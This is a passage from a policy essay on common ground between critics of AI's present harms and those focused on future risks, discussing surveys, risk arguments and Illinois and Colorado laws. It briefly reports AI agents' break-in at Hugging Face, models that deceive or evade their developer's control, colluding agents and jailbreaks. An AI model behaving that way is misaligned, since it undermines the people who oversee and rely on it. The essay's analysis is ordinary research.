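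Some shared research would be even easier, because neither side would have to give anything up. For example, both would benefit from knowing whether public criticism of a biased or unsafe product makes the company fix it, or whether codes of ethics change what programmers do.

### How such agreements break down

Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal has weaknesses, one of which is that an agreement may be brittle. People who never discussed their reasons don't know where their agreement ends, and they may find out at a bad moment. Suppose both sides support a law that creates a regulator to test AI systems for "unacceptable risk". The regulator can afford to test hiring software or frontier models in its first year, but not both. The law passed partly because nobody had asked which should come first, so an official has to decide.

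Sunstein describes the same thing in ordinary regulation. American legislators often could create an agency only by agreeing that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", or must leave a margin of safety. People who weren't part of the agreement then work out what those words mean. Such laws can still be useful, but much of the dispute moves to the agency, where the side with more staff and money may have an advantage.

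If the two sides settle quickly on one policy, they may also cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. Campaigners who unite behind watermarks, for instance, might all have come to prefer making developers liable for harm if they had argued for longer. Stix and Maas therefore see these agreements as stopgaps and expect deeper debate to be necessary in the long run.

Their other worry is that people will agree on something too vague to act on. They contrast a certification scheme that requires named safety tests with a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI. The statement does harm if it makes people stop arguing, because the disagreement remains and no policy exists. Careful drafting can prevent vagueness, though fewer people will sign. It does less to prevent brittleness, because no bill can anticipate every case that might divide its supporters.

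### Redrawing the line between the camps

An earlier proposal, Seth Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), tried to get rid of the two camps altogether. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called them presentists and futurists, and thought they were wasting energy on each other. He also noted that people object to racial bias because they believe everyone counts equally, yet the same belief can lead someone to neglect today's racial bias. If future people count equally too, and there may be vastly more of them, the distant future can take priority.

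Baum suggested a different division. "Intellectualists" want to develop AI for its own sake, as a scientific achievement, while "societalists" want to develop it for its effects on society. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be on the same side, and their opponents would be researchers who think the consequences are someone else's job. Baum saw three things societalists could do together:

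- Make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Norms tend to last, so researchers who learn to worry about discrimination now might apply the same habit to more powerful systems later.
- Do technical research that is useful at any level of capability. His example is a 2016 paper on avoiding unintended harm from AI systems. One of its authors, Dario Amodei, said that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI.
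- Build up government expertise and institutions. Officials who learn to regulate today's AI will be better prepared for what comes next.

The last of these still holds up, since a government that can't inspect a benefits model is unlikely to manage a frontier model. Baum's division fits the field less well now. In 2026 the people building the most capable systems mostly say they are doing it for humanity's benefit, which would make them societalists. The division also has no obvious place for someone who builds AI mainly for money, and present-harm critics often consider such people the main problem.

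Baum recommends emphasising near-term issues because researchers and policymakers find them easier to care about. Some of the people this attracts may then start to think about future generations and become futurists. He calls this a win for both sides. It may be, but it invites the same distrust as other tactical support for present-harm causes. He also cites a suggestion that laws should use general terms, such as telling developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society, so that they stay relevant as technology changes. Such wording is close to the vagueness Stix and Maas warned about three years later, and it may not make clear what anyone should do about current systems.

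### Trying to agree on the risks themselves

Others hope to change what the two sides think of each other's subject. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh call the divide a mistake. They argue that people who worry about the long term should pay attention to current issues, because policies and collaborations established now could strongly affect what happens later. People who work on current issues could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This gives each side a selfish reason to read the other's work. But present-harm critics benefit only if the forecasts are good, which many of them doubt.

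Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management, which companies already use to handle very different dangers at once. The usual tool is a matrix that classifies each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and discrimination by AI systems as extremely likely but lower in potential impact overall. They imagine a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether a business so dependent on carbon has a future. A competent board would plan for both, in proportion to each risk.

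The method also separates recognising a risk from acting on it. A company can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. A critic could therefore agree that extinction belongs on the matrix but argue for tolerating the risk for now. Sætra and Danaher think this would let people debate whether attention really is so scarce, and whether the other side gives a risk too much weight.

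This is nearly the opposite of Sunstein's approach. To fill in a risk matrix, people have to agree on how likely each harm is, and the two sides can't agree on the likelihood of catastrophe. Critics would also have to accept that anyone can measure such risks neutrally. Sætra and Danaher recognise that some people regard even the choice of which risks to measure as political. They quote Emily Bender's remark that people who focus on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, and they doubt that such critics would sit down to fill in a matrix. They think a limited truce of the kind Stix and Maas propose is still possible with these critics, perhaps to require audits of algorithms or ban military uses of AI, but they call the chance "perhaps slim".

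### Three imaginary bills

A simple example shows how much two groups can agree on without agreeing about risk. Suppose a parliament is considering bills X, Y and Z. The table scores each bill against current law, with positive scores for bills that would improve on it and negative scores for bills that would make things worse. It also scores combinations of bills, assuming their effects add up.

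| What passes | Effect on present harm | Effect on future risk |
|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | +1 |
| Y | +1 | +3 |
| Z | +4 | −1 |
| X and Y | +4 | +4 |
| X and Z | +7 | 0 |
| Y and Z | +5 | +2 |
| X, Y and Z | +8 | +3 |

Suppose also that present-harm critics look only at the first column of scores, and future-risk advocates only at the second. Both groups would rather have either X or Y than nothing, so X and Y are shared policy aims, while only the critics want Z. The critics prefer X and the advocates prefer Y, but both groups can vote for each of these two bills.

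If parliament has time for one bill, the critics will push for Z and the advocates for Y. X is both groups' second choice, so it is the natural compromise. If there is time for two, passing X and Y would give the critics as much as Z alone would. The conflict is therefore much milder when more bills can pass, although the critics would still prefer a pair that included Z.

The advocates might also accept Z in exchange for Y, since the two together leave them better off than current law. This trade is riskier than agreement on a shared aim, because if a court later strikes down Y, the advocates are left with only Z, which they never wanted.

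Most people are less single-minded than these two groups. Let *w* be the weight someone gives to future risk, from 0 for a person who ignores it to 1 for one who cares about nothing else. The value of a bill to that person is (1 − *w*) times its score on present harm plus *w* times its score on future risk. This gives 3 − 2*w* for X, 1 + 2*w* for Y and 4 − 5*w* for Z. Z is the best bill for anyone whose *w* is below one third, X is best between one third and one half, and Y is best above one half. But Z is better than current law for everyone whose *w* is below 0.8. For example, someone whose *w* is 0.75 would prefer Y but would still vote for Z if it were the only bill on offer.

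The example unrealistically assumes that everyone accepts the scores. Some disagreements are harmless. Critics who think uncontrollable AI is a fantasy would put zeros throughout the second column and still vote the same way. Disagreement about the first column matters more. If the critics came to believe that Y would help the largest companies keep out competitors, they might change its +1 to −1, and Y would no longer be a shared aim.

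### What 3,550 papers have in common

The most detailed attempt to find common ground is a survey of the research itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, first describe four ways in which the two fields deal with the tension between them:

- Radical confrontation: each tries to discredit the other.
- Disengagement: people refuse to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality.
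- Compartmentalized coexistence: the two share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas.
- Critical bridging: they state openly where they disagree, and work together on particular problems where they can.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging. An incompletely theorized agreement doesn't quite fit any of the four approaches, because the two sides work together but avoid their disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think avoiding it lets caricatures survive, such as the belief that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist. Sunstein would probably reply that busy people can't resolve everything before they act.

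To find problems worth connecting across the two fields, they collected 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, with a cutoff of 9 July 2025. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers.

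The two of them drew up lists of the risks and remedies that each field discusses, with 60 types of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order to reduce bias, and assigned each paper up to three categories. The annotator did this twice, once using only the list for the paper's own field and once using both lists. An ethics paper that fitted a category from the safety list was a sign of overlap.

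Each field studied some problems that the other rarely covered. Only ethics papers discussed at any length software that manages workers, people's inability to challenge automated decisions, or the collection of data without consent. Safety papers contained almost all the discussion of systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve the people affected in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

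Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven types of risk that both fields study, usually for different purposes:

| Shared problem | Typical interest in ethics papers | Typical interest in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can interpret | Explanations that affected people can use | Monitoring and controlling the system |
| Poorly specified systems | Misunderstandings between people and AI, biases that emerge in use | Wrong requirements or mistaken beliefs about capabilities |
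| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Undisclosed training data | Provenance, copyright, abusive content | Capabilities and memorisation |
| Data that changes over time | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands, and recently jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) | Jailbreaks and tampering with training data |

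The writing in the two fields has also grown more alike. The researchers used a language model to turn each title and abstract into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how close the two collections were in each year. The collections grew closer mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. This may mean that safety researchers have taken up some of the ethics field's concerns. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may recently have made all scientific prose more uniform. Both fields also now write about the same language models, which could bring their vocabulary closer without changing anyone's priorities.

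The categories depend on one person's judgement, and no second annotator checked them. Titles and abstracts can show what a paper is about, but not reliably how seriously it treats a subject. The collection leaves out blog posts, although much of the argument about AI safety takes place there. It also leaves out disagreements that may be irreconcilable, because the researchers chose to look for problems the fields could share. They admit that this choice may lead them to underrate confrontation where compromise would weaken the rules.

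Another difficulty is that AI safety research does not always reflect concern about future catastrophe. The most common subjects in the safety collection include poor modelling choices and systems that fail on unfamiliar data, which an engineer can study without any opinion about extinction. Some of the overlap may therefore be between ethics researchers and ordinary engineers.

Even a complete list of the topics that AI ethics and AI safety share would not show which policies they both support. Interpretability is among the most prominent topics in both fields, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want to stop it from failing. A parliament could give every benefit claimant a right to an explanation without helping laboratories detect deceptive models, or require laboratories to monitor their models'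 internal workings without helping claimants. The two fields could also study the same freely downloadable models but support opposite laws on them, if one cared most about outside scrutiny and the other about misuse.

Two groups can support the same policy even if they work on different topics. An ecologist and a drug researcher may never read each other's work, but both can support a law that protects a rare plant. Someone looking for a shared aim in AI policy would learn more by showing both groups a bill and asking whether they prefer it to current law than by comparing the topics they study.

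## The case that present harms and future risks have the same cause

Some people think critics of AI's present harms and advocates focused on its future risks have overlapping policy aims because the harms that worry each side have the same cause. If they are right, the two groups share a diagnosis and a goal, not just a coincidental interest in the same law, and have reason to work together even when no suitable bill has been proposed.

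This claim has two versions, and someone can accept either without the other. The political version is that the power of a few companies causes both present harms and future risks. The causal version is that the harm AI does now could itself make a later catastrophe more likely.

### A few companies and everyone else

Some campaigners made the political argument soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It goes roughly like this:

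1. AI harms people only because somebody chooses to build and use it.
2. A few companies make most of these choices for the most capable systems, and other people have little say.
3. The companies gain money and influence by building ever more capable systems, while everyone else bears the harm.
4. Both sides should therefore want to curb the companies, above all by slowing or stopping the pursuit of AGI.

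The campaigners thought their case held whichever side was right about the technology. If language models are only stochastic parrots, the promise of AGI attracts money to the companies and gives them an excuse for the harm they already do. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In either case, rules that cover only finished products would not be enough, because research brings a company influence that makes later deployment more likely, and a sufficiently dangerous system is a threat as soon as it exists.

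This requires much more of both sides than agreeing on a bill. Future-risk advocates would have to accept the critics' account of who is to blame, and critics would have to oppose some research as well as harmful products. The campaigners suggested using competition law, copyright suits and liability for harmful outputs. They also pointed out that much smaller coalitions had, for at least a decade, held back solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

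Many critics already accept the part about companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who says the real danger is "already in the hands of a few companies". But people can agree about who holds the power and still disagree about what to do first. The paper concludes that governments should give priority to job losses, bias and concentrated computing power. It gives a near-term catastrophe a low probability, partly because, after 60 years of warnings, there was no sign of AI that improves itself or strategically works against its makers. That claim has become harder to defend since December 2025 because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

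The argument also fits some present harms better than others. It fits chatbots that hurt their users and the badly paid work of labelling data, since AI companies are directly responsible for both. It fits the Dutch case less well, because the tax office was not an AI company and closing every frontier laboratory would not have helped the parents it accused.

Defenders of the argument can reply that companies also help governments watch people. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes partnerships between Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, and more than 2,000 US police departments. This extends the argument to some public surveillance, but the obvious remedy is a rule on what police may do with the footage, and such a rule has little to do with AGI.

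### Dividing power or centralising it

If a system could escape control no matter who builds it, it hardly matters who owns the company. Breaking up companies is a natural remedy for concentrated power, but it could make this danger worse. Suppose one dominant laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of building an uncontrollable system, and a government splits it into five laboratories that each have the same chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory builds such a system rises to about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure might be lower, because laboratories that use similar methods would tend to fail or succeed together. It might be higher if competition made all of them less careful.

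Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Merging them would probably reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete and China might speed up in response. It would also concentrate power. No Western rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, the rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, and the project would have closer ties to the US government. A small group might find it easier to seize permanent control, for instance by secretly making the system loyal to them.

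Lawmakers could restrict such a project, perhaps by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But a company with competitors has to offer people good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its technology only because a policy required it, and policies are easier to reverse than competitive pressure. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, but warns against confidence either way. Its later proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, is meant to address both dangers through an international monopoly that would also stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

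Critics who regard concentrated power as the main danger have reason to distrust any plan of this kind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor object that defending against superintelligence means putting AI under central control. They worry more about what people will do with AI, including terrorism, cyberattacks and business practices that increase inequality. They think these risks call for spreading power and resources, often by making AI more widely available. The institute's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading rely on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defences across society.

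A halt that applied to everyone would avoid much of this dilemma, because it would neither add developers nor leave one in charge. The political argument therefore supports stopping the pursuit of AGI better than it supports changing who pursues it. But somebody would have to enforce the halt, and inspectors with access to every large data centre would have considerable power of their own.

### How today's harms could make a catastrophe likelier

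Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the causal argument with an idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk factor is something that may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers is the usual example. They argue that AI already has effects of this kind, and that it would have them even if nobody ever built AGI. These are their main pathways:

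| Effect of existing AI | What might follow | Catastrophes it could make likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states over AI | Less attention to safety, pressure to build new weapons | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, uncontrolled AI |
| False and divisive content online | Distrust and political deadlock | Pandemics, extreme climate change |
| Surveillance of citizens | Governments that nobody can remove | Permanent repressive rule |
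| Richer and more powerful companies | Lobbying that weakens political decisions | Any that needs a competent government response |
| Energy use | More greenhouse gas emissions | Extreme climate change |

False content can make a pandemic worse. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, which tends to promote anger and division. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather like-minded people into large groups and gradually make them more receptive to disinformation. Realistic fake recordings make lies more convincing. They also let a guilty politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. People then find it harder to agree on facts, and they trust officials less. When a pandemic arrives, more of them refuse to isolate or get vaccinated, so the disease spreads further.

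The first steps have better support than the last. False claims about vaccines spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is less clear how much synthetic media would add. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think the success of crude "cheap fakes" shows how much damage better ones could do, but it could equally mean that better ones aren't needed to deceive people. The last step, from a badly handled pandemic to the end of civilisation, is the hardest to support. COVID-19 came nowhere near that, and people facing a much deadlier disease might follow advice they would otherwise ignore.

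A risk factor can also be real but small. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that could kill everyone, and distrust raises the chance of a failed response from 10 to 12 per cent. Removing the distrust would then cut the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points (1 per cent of 2 percentage points). With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 1.6 million lives, enough to justify a good deal of effort. But these numbers are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer no estimates of their own.

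They compare the pathways but call any conclusions speculative at best. Their tentative ranking is awkward for anyone who hopes to unite the two groups. Rivalry between states looks most important because it affects five of the six sources of catastrophe they consider, while surveillance, which present-harm critics have campaigned against for years, affects only one. Discrimination is not among the pathways, although they don't claim the list is complete. Someone who chose policies from this analysis might well work on arms control rather than benefit scores.

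### Sudden catastrophe and slow collapse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly describe how AI could make other dangers worse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI's smaller harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe. She distinguishes decisive risk, the familiar danger of an abrupt disaster caused by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar, since each one seems minor but together they may change the climate irreversibly.

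Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

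Critics who dismiss superintelligence as fantasy could take this scenario seriously, because it mainly requires more of what they already oppose. Kasirzadeh concludes that treating social and existential risks as separate subjects is a mistake.

The obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That disruption was global, but most economies recovered, so the example only partly supports her argument. The idea of an irreversible collapse needs more support than this, and she accepts that researchers still have to model and validate it.

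In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control through ordinary incentives, without a collapse, a hostile machine or any single breakthrough. In their account, companies replace workers and managers with AI, AI-generated material reshapes culture, and governments hand over more of their work. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people no longer have the influence to change them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path in which people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford to survive. The remedies it considers mainly concern how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. A trade union could support such measures without any opinion about superintelligence, but the measures would not stop an AI system that had escaped from a laboratory.

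Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one problem worsens another but, he argues, none in which society corrects itself. Workers have fought back before, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, since the European Union's stronger social protection might absorb job losses better.

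Jedlička's objection suggests a better argument for an alliance than the scenarios do. Unions, courts and regulators that fight present harms may stop those harms from accumulating, so future-risk advocates have a reason to support them. But the better these institutions work, the less likely a slow catastrophe becomes, and the more reason those advocates have to concentrate on a sudden one.

Kasirzadeh herself proposes different remedies for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk, she recommends centralised control, as with nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole financial system. She wants governments to do both, but they could fund one and neglect the other.

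### Whether fixing a present harm lowers a later risk

The causal argument matters for policy only if reducing a present harm also reduces the later risk. None of these works measures whether it does. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, also want more attention to slow harms, but they present the mechanisms as hypotheses to test. The evidence they cite is useful for understanding how repeated use affects people, but it has almost no bearing on whether civilisation will survive. Social media users who got approval for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents and worse moods in others. People who used AI companions felt less lonely for a while.

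Li and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. If a chatbot user is isolated, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. An average can also hide harm to a particular group. For extinction, a further difficulty is that nobody can compare worlds that survived with worlds that did not.

Researchers could still test parts of the chain, for instance by comparing regions that regulate social media feeds with similar regions that don't, to see whether trust in health officials or vaccination rates change. A clear improvement would make it more credible that regulating feeds leads to a better pandemic response, but it would not show how much the risk of extinction had fallen.

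Some fixes might reduce one risk but increase another. A government that forces platforms to delete false posts may handle the next pandemic better, but it also creates a tool that a repressive successor could use against its critics.

### A common opponent without a common remedy

Suppose a factory poisons a river and underpays its workers. The neighbours and the workers have the same opponent, and both may blame an owner who answers to nobody. But the neighbours need a filter on the waste pipe and the workers need a pay rise, and neither remedy solves the other group's problem. Closing the factory would stop the pollution but put the workers out of a job. The two groups could still campaign together to stop the owner from influencing the local council.

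The case for a common cause is strongest where companies use their power to influence the rules. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount a dispute in February 2021 over the Australian government's proposal to make platforms pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the dispute ended in an agreement. A company that can put this much pressure on a government over payments for news could do the same over a discrimination law or a limit on training frontier models. Critics of present harms and advocates focused on future risks could resist that pressure together, and then each ask the government for different laws.

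## Policies that serve both aims and policies that divide them

Some laws might give critics of AI's present harms and advocates focused on its future risks what they each want. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had talked to advocates across the spectrum, proposed several in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024). They thought the feud between the two groups was helping technology companies, whose lobbyists had arguably overtaken the people who wanted regulation. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had made little progress.

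A policy that sounds useful to both sides may still do nothing for one of them if the law doesn't cover the systems or organisations that side is worried about.

### Six proposals from 2024

Arnold and Toner's first proposal is for governments to employ more people who understand AI, by paying them better, hiring them faster and funding their agencies properly. Any regulator needs such staff, whichever harms it is supposed to prevent, but legislatures don't always provide enough money to hire them. *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions that the Colorado General Assembly passed in May 2026, gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would take 0.4 of an extra employee.

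Both sides also want more money for the science of measuring AI systems. In 2024 most detailed risk assessments came from the developers themselves and relied on "red teamers", people who try to provoke a system into misbehaving. Their methods varied, so nobody could reliably repeat the tests or compare two systems, and a marketing team could pick the flattering numbers. Both sides would gain from better methods, but they need different tests. Someone checking whether a benefits model picks out foreign parents twice as often as other parents needs claimants' records, while someone checking whether a chatbot could help build a biological weapon needs biologists and a secure laboratory. Most of a measurement budget could easily go to one side's tests.

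Independent audits are the third proposal. The US government could refuse to buy at least some kinds of AI systems unless an outside auditor has certified them. It could also create a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the firms auditing listed American companies. The supervisory body would be more useful for an alliance, because it could set standards for audits of both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

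Volunteers already collect public reports of AI incidents, and Arnold and Toner want a government-backed system with powers to investigate, like the one in aviation. Such a system is probably the best candidate for a policy aim that both groups can share. One public register could hold reports of both a wrongly stopped benefit payment and an AI agent's break-in at another company, and adding one kind of report doesn't make the other less useful.

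A shared disclosure rule would cover any developer whose systems affect people's rights or safety, including frontier developers. The developer might have to reveal its training data, its internal test results and how it manages risk. Critics of present harms could check the training data for copied or abusive material, and future-risk advocates could check the test results for early signs of danger.

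The last proposal is to settle who pays when AI causes harm. Arnold and Toner think both sides already agree that developers of unreasonably risky systems should be liable. But liability works better for present harms than for future disasters. A wrongly accused parent can sue an agency that still exists and has money. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most 1 per cent of it, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to avoid the worst disasters.

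Arnold and Toner say their list is not a full agenda and that none of it will be easy. Most of the items are about gathering information. Only liability would directly make it more expensive to cause harm. Nothing on the list would by itself stop a welfare agency from using a discriminatory score or a laboratory from training a more dangerous model.

### What two opposing forecasts have in common

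In 2025 two well-known forecasts of AI's future contradicted each other. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described a rapid path to superintelligence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* expected gradual change, as with electricity. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, explained why a "middle ground" was hard to find. That July, at a two-day workshop at CSET, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then wrote down what the two sides agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

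Five of their eleven points of agreement are forecasts. They expect AI to remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything people can do just as well, but faster and cheaper. They agree that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, but that if it arrived within a decade, it would not be normal at all. They expect AI systems to match experts on most existing tests soon, but think these systems might still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet.

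The other six bear on policy:

- Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.
- Current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need better legal protection.
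- Governments need the technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits and shows people where the risks are.
- A rapid, secret increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Much of this overlaps with Arnold and Toner's list. The overlap shows that people can support the same rules for frontier developers while disagreeing about whether superintelligence is a few years away. The three *AI 2027* writers put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

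But an agreement between forecasters is not quite an agreement between the two groups of critics. None of the eleven points mentions discrimination, surveillance or the people who label data. A present-harm critic might also dislike the point about AI spreading through the economy, since a welfare agency that buys a risk score is part of that spread. The ban on AI control of government decisions might not have helped the Dutch parents, because the tax office could have argued that civil servants made the decisions.

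The policy points also hide a disagreement about the long run. *AI 2027* suggests it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown it to be safe. It also predicts that other controls on very capable systems will fail if alignment remains unsolved, while Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on those controls.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois was the first American state to turn the demand for independent audits into law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York don't require audits, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

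The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its audit requirement applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act would therefore not require an audit if a small company sold a state agency a model that scores benefit claimants for fraud.

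Lowering those thresholds would not help claimants much, because the audit is about catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
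- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Dutch affair ruined tens of thousands of families but involved none of these. Even if a frontier developer itself sold a discriminatory benefits score, the Act would not require its auditor to look for discrimination.

From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Each year, the developer must also hire an auditor with no financial ties to it beyond the fee, who checks whether it has substantially complied and examines its internal controls. Since the company chooses the thresholds in its own plan, it could pass by carefully following a weak one. This is still an improvement on a voluntary promise such as the White House accord that six companies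 signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for independent evaluation of their models but isn't legally binding, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) points out. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though these are modest sums for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

The Act's incident-reporting rules are similarly narrow. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone is injured or killed. Deception by a model counts if the model was subverting its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if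 the agents' conduct met the definition of deception, and whether it did is debatable. A wrongly stopped benefit payment would not count. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2029. Arnold and Toner had proposed a public register, which would be more useful to both sides.

Critics who care mainly about discrimination have no strong reason to oppose the Illinois Act, but little reason to campaign for it. Supporting it is a shared aim only for critics who also value a check on the largest companies for its own sake.

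### Colorado's law and the benefit score

National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) describes two main kinds of state AI law. One covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and the other covers particular products such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado's law fits neither, because it applies when an organisation uses software to help make important decisions about a person's employment, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The software need not be advanced, but it must process personal data, and its output, such as a score, must affect the decision. The law has no computing or revenue threshold and, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), no exemption for small businesses.

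Colorado's original 2024 law was stricter. It imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination and required an annual impact assessment. The legislature delayed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued the state that April, and the US Justice Department asked to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

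The replacement mainly gives people information and a chance to object. An organisation must tell them it is using such software. If the decision goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to explain what part the software played. They can then ask it to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a trained person with authority to overrule the result review it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that people have no right to correct the score itself, and that the organisation must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

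The law might not have helped the Dutch parents, even though these provisions seem to suit their case. It excludes activities relating to "technologies used for fraud prevention", and the agency could argue that its score was such a technology. The law would also apply only if the agency counted as a "person doing business in Colorado". The right to an explanation arises only when a decision denies, ends or reduces a benefit, so selecting a family for extra checks might not trigger it. A judge could reject some of these arguments. But a critic of welfare algorithms who saw that the law mentions "public benefits" could easily miss the fraud-prevention exclusion, which matters most.

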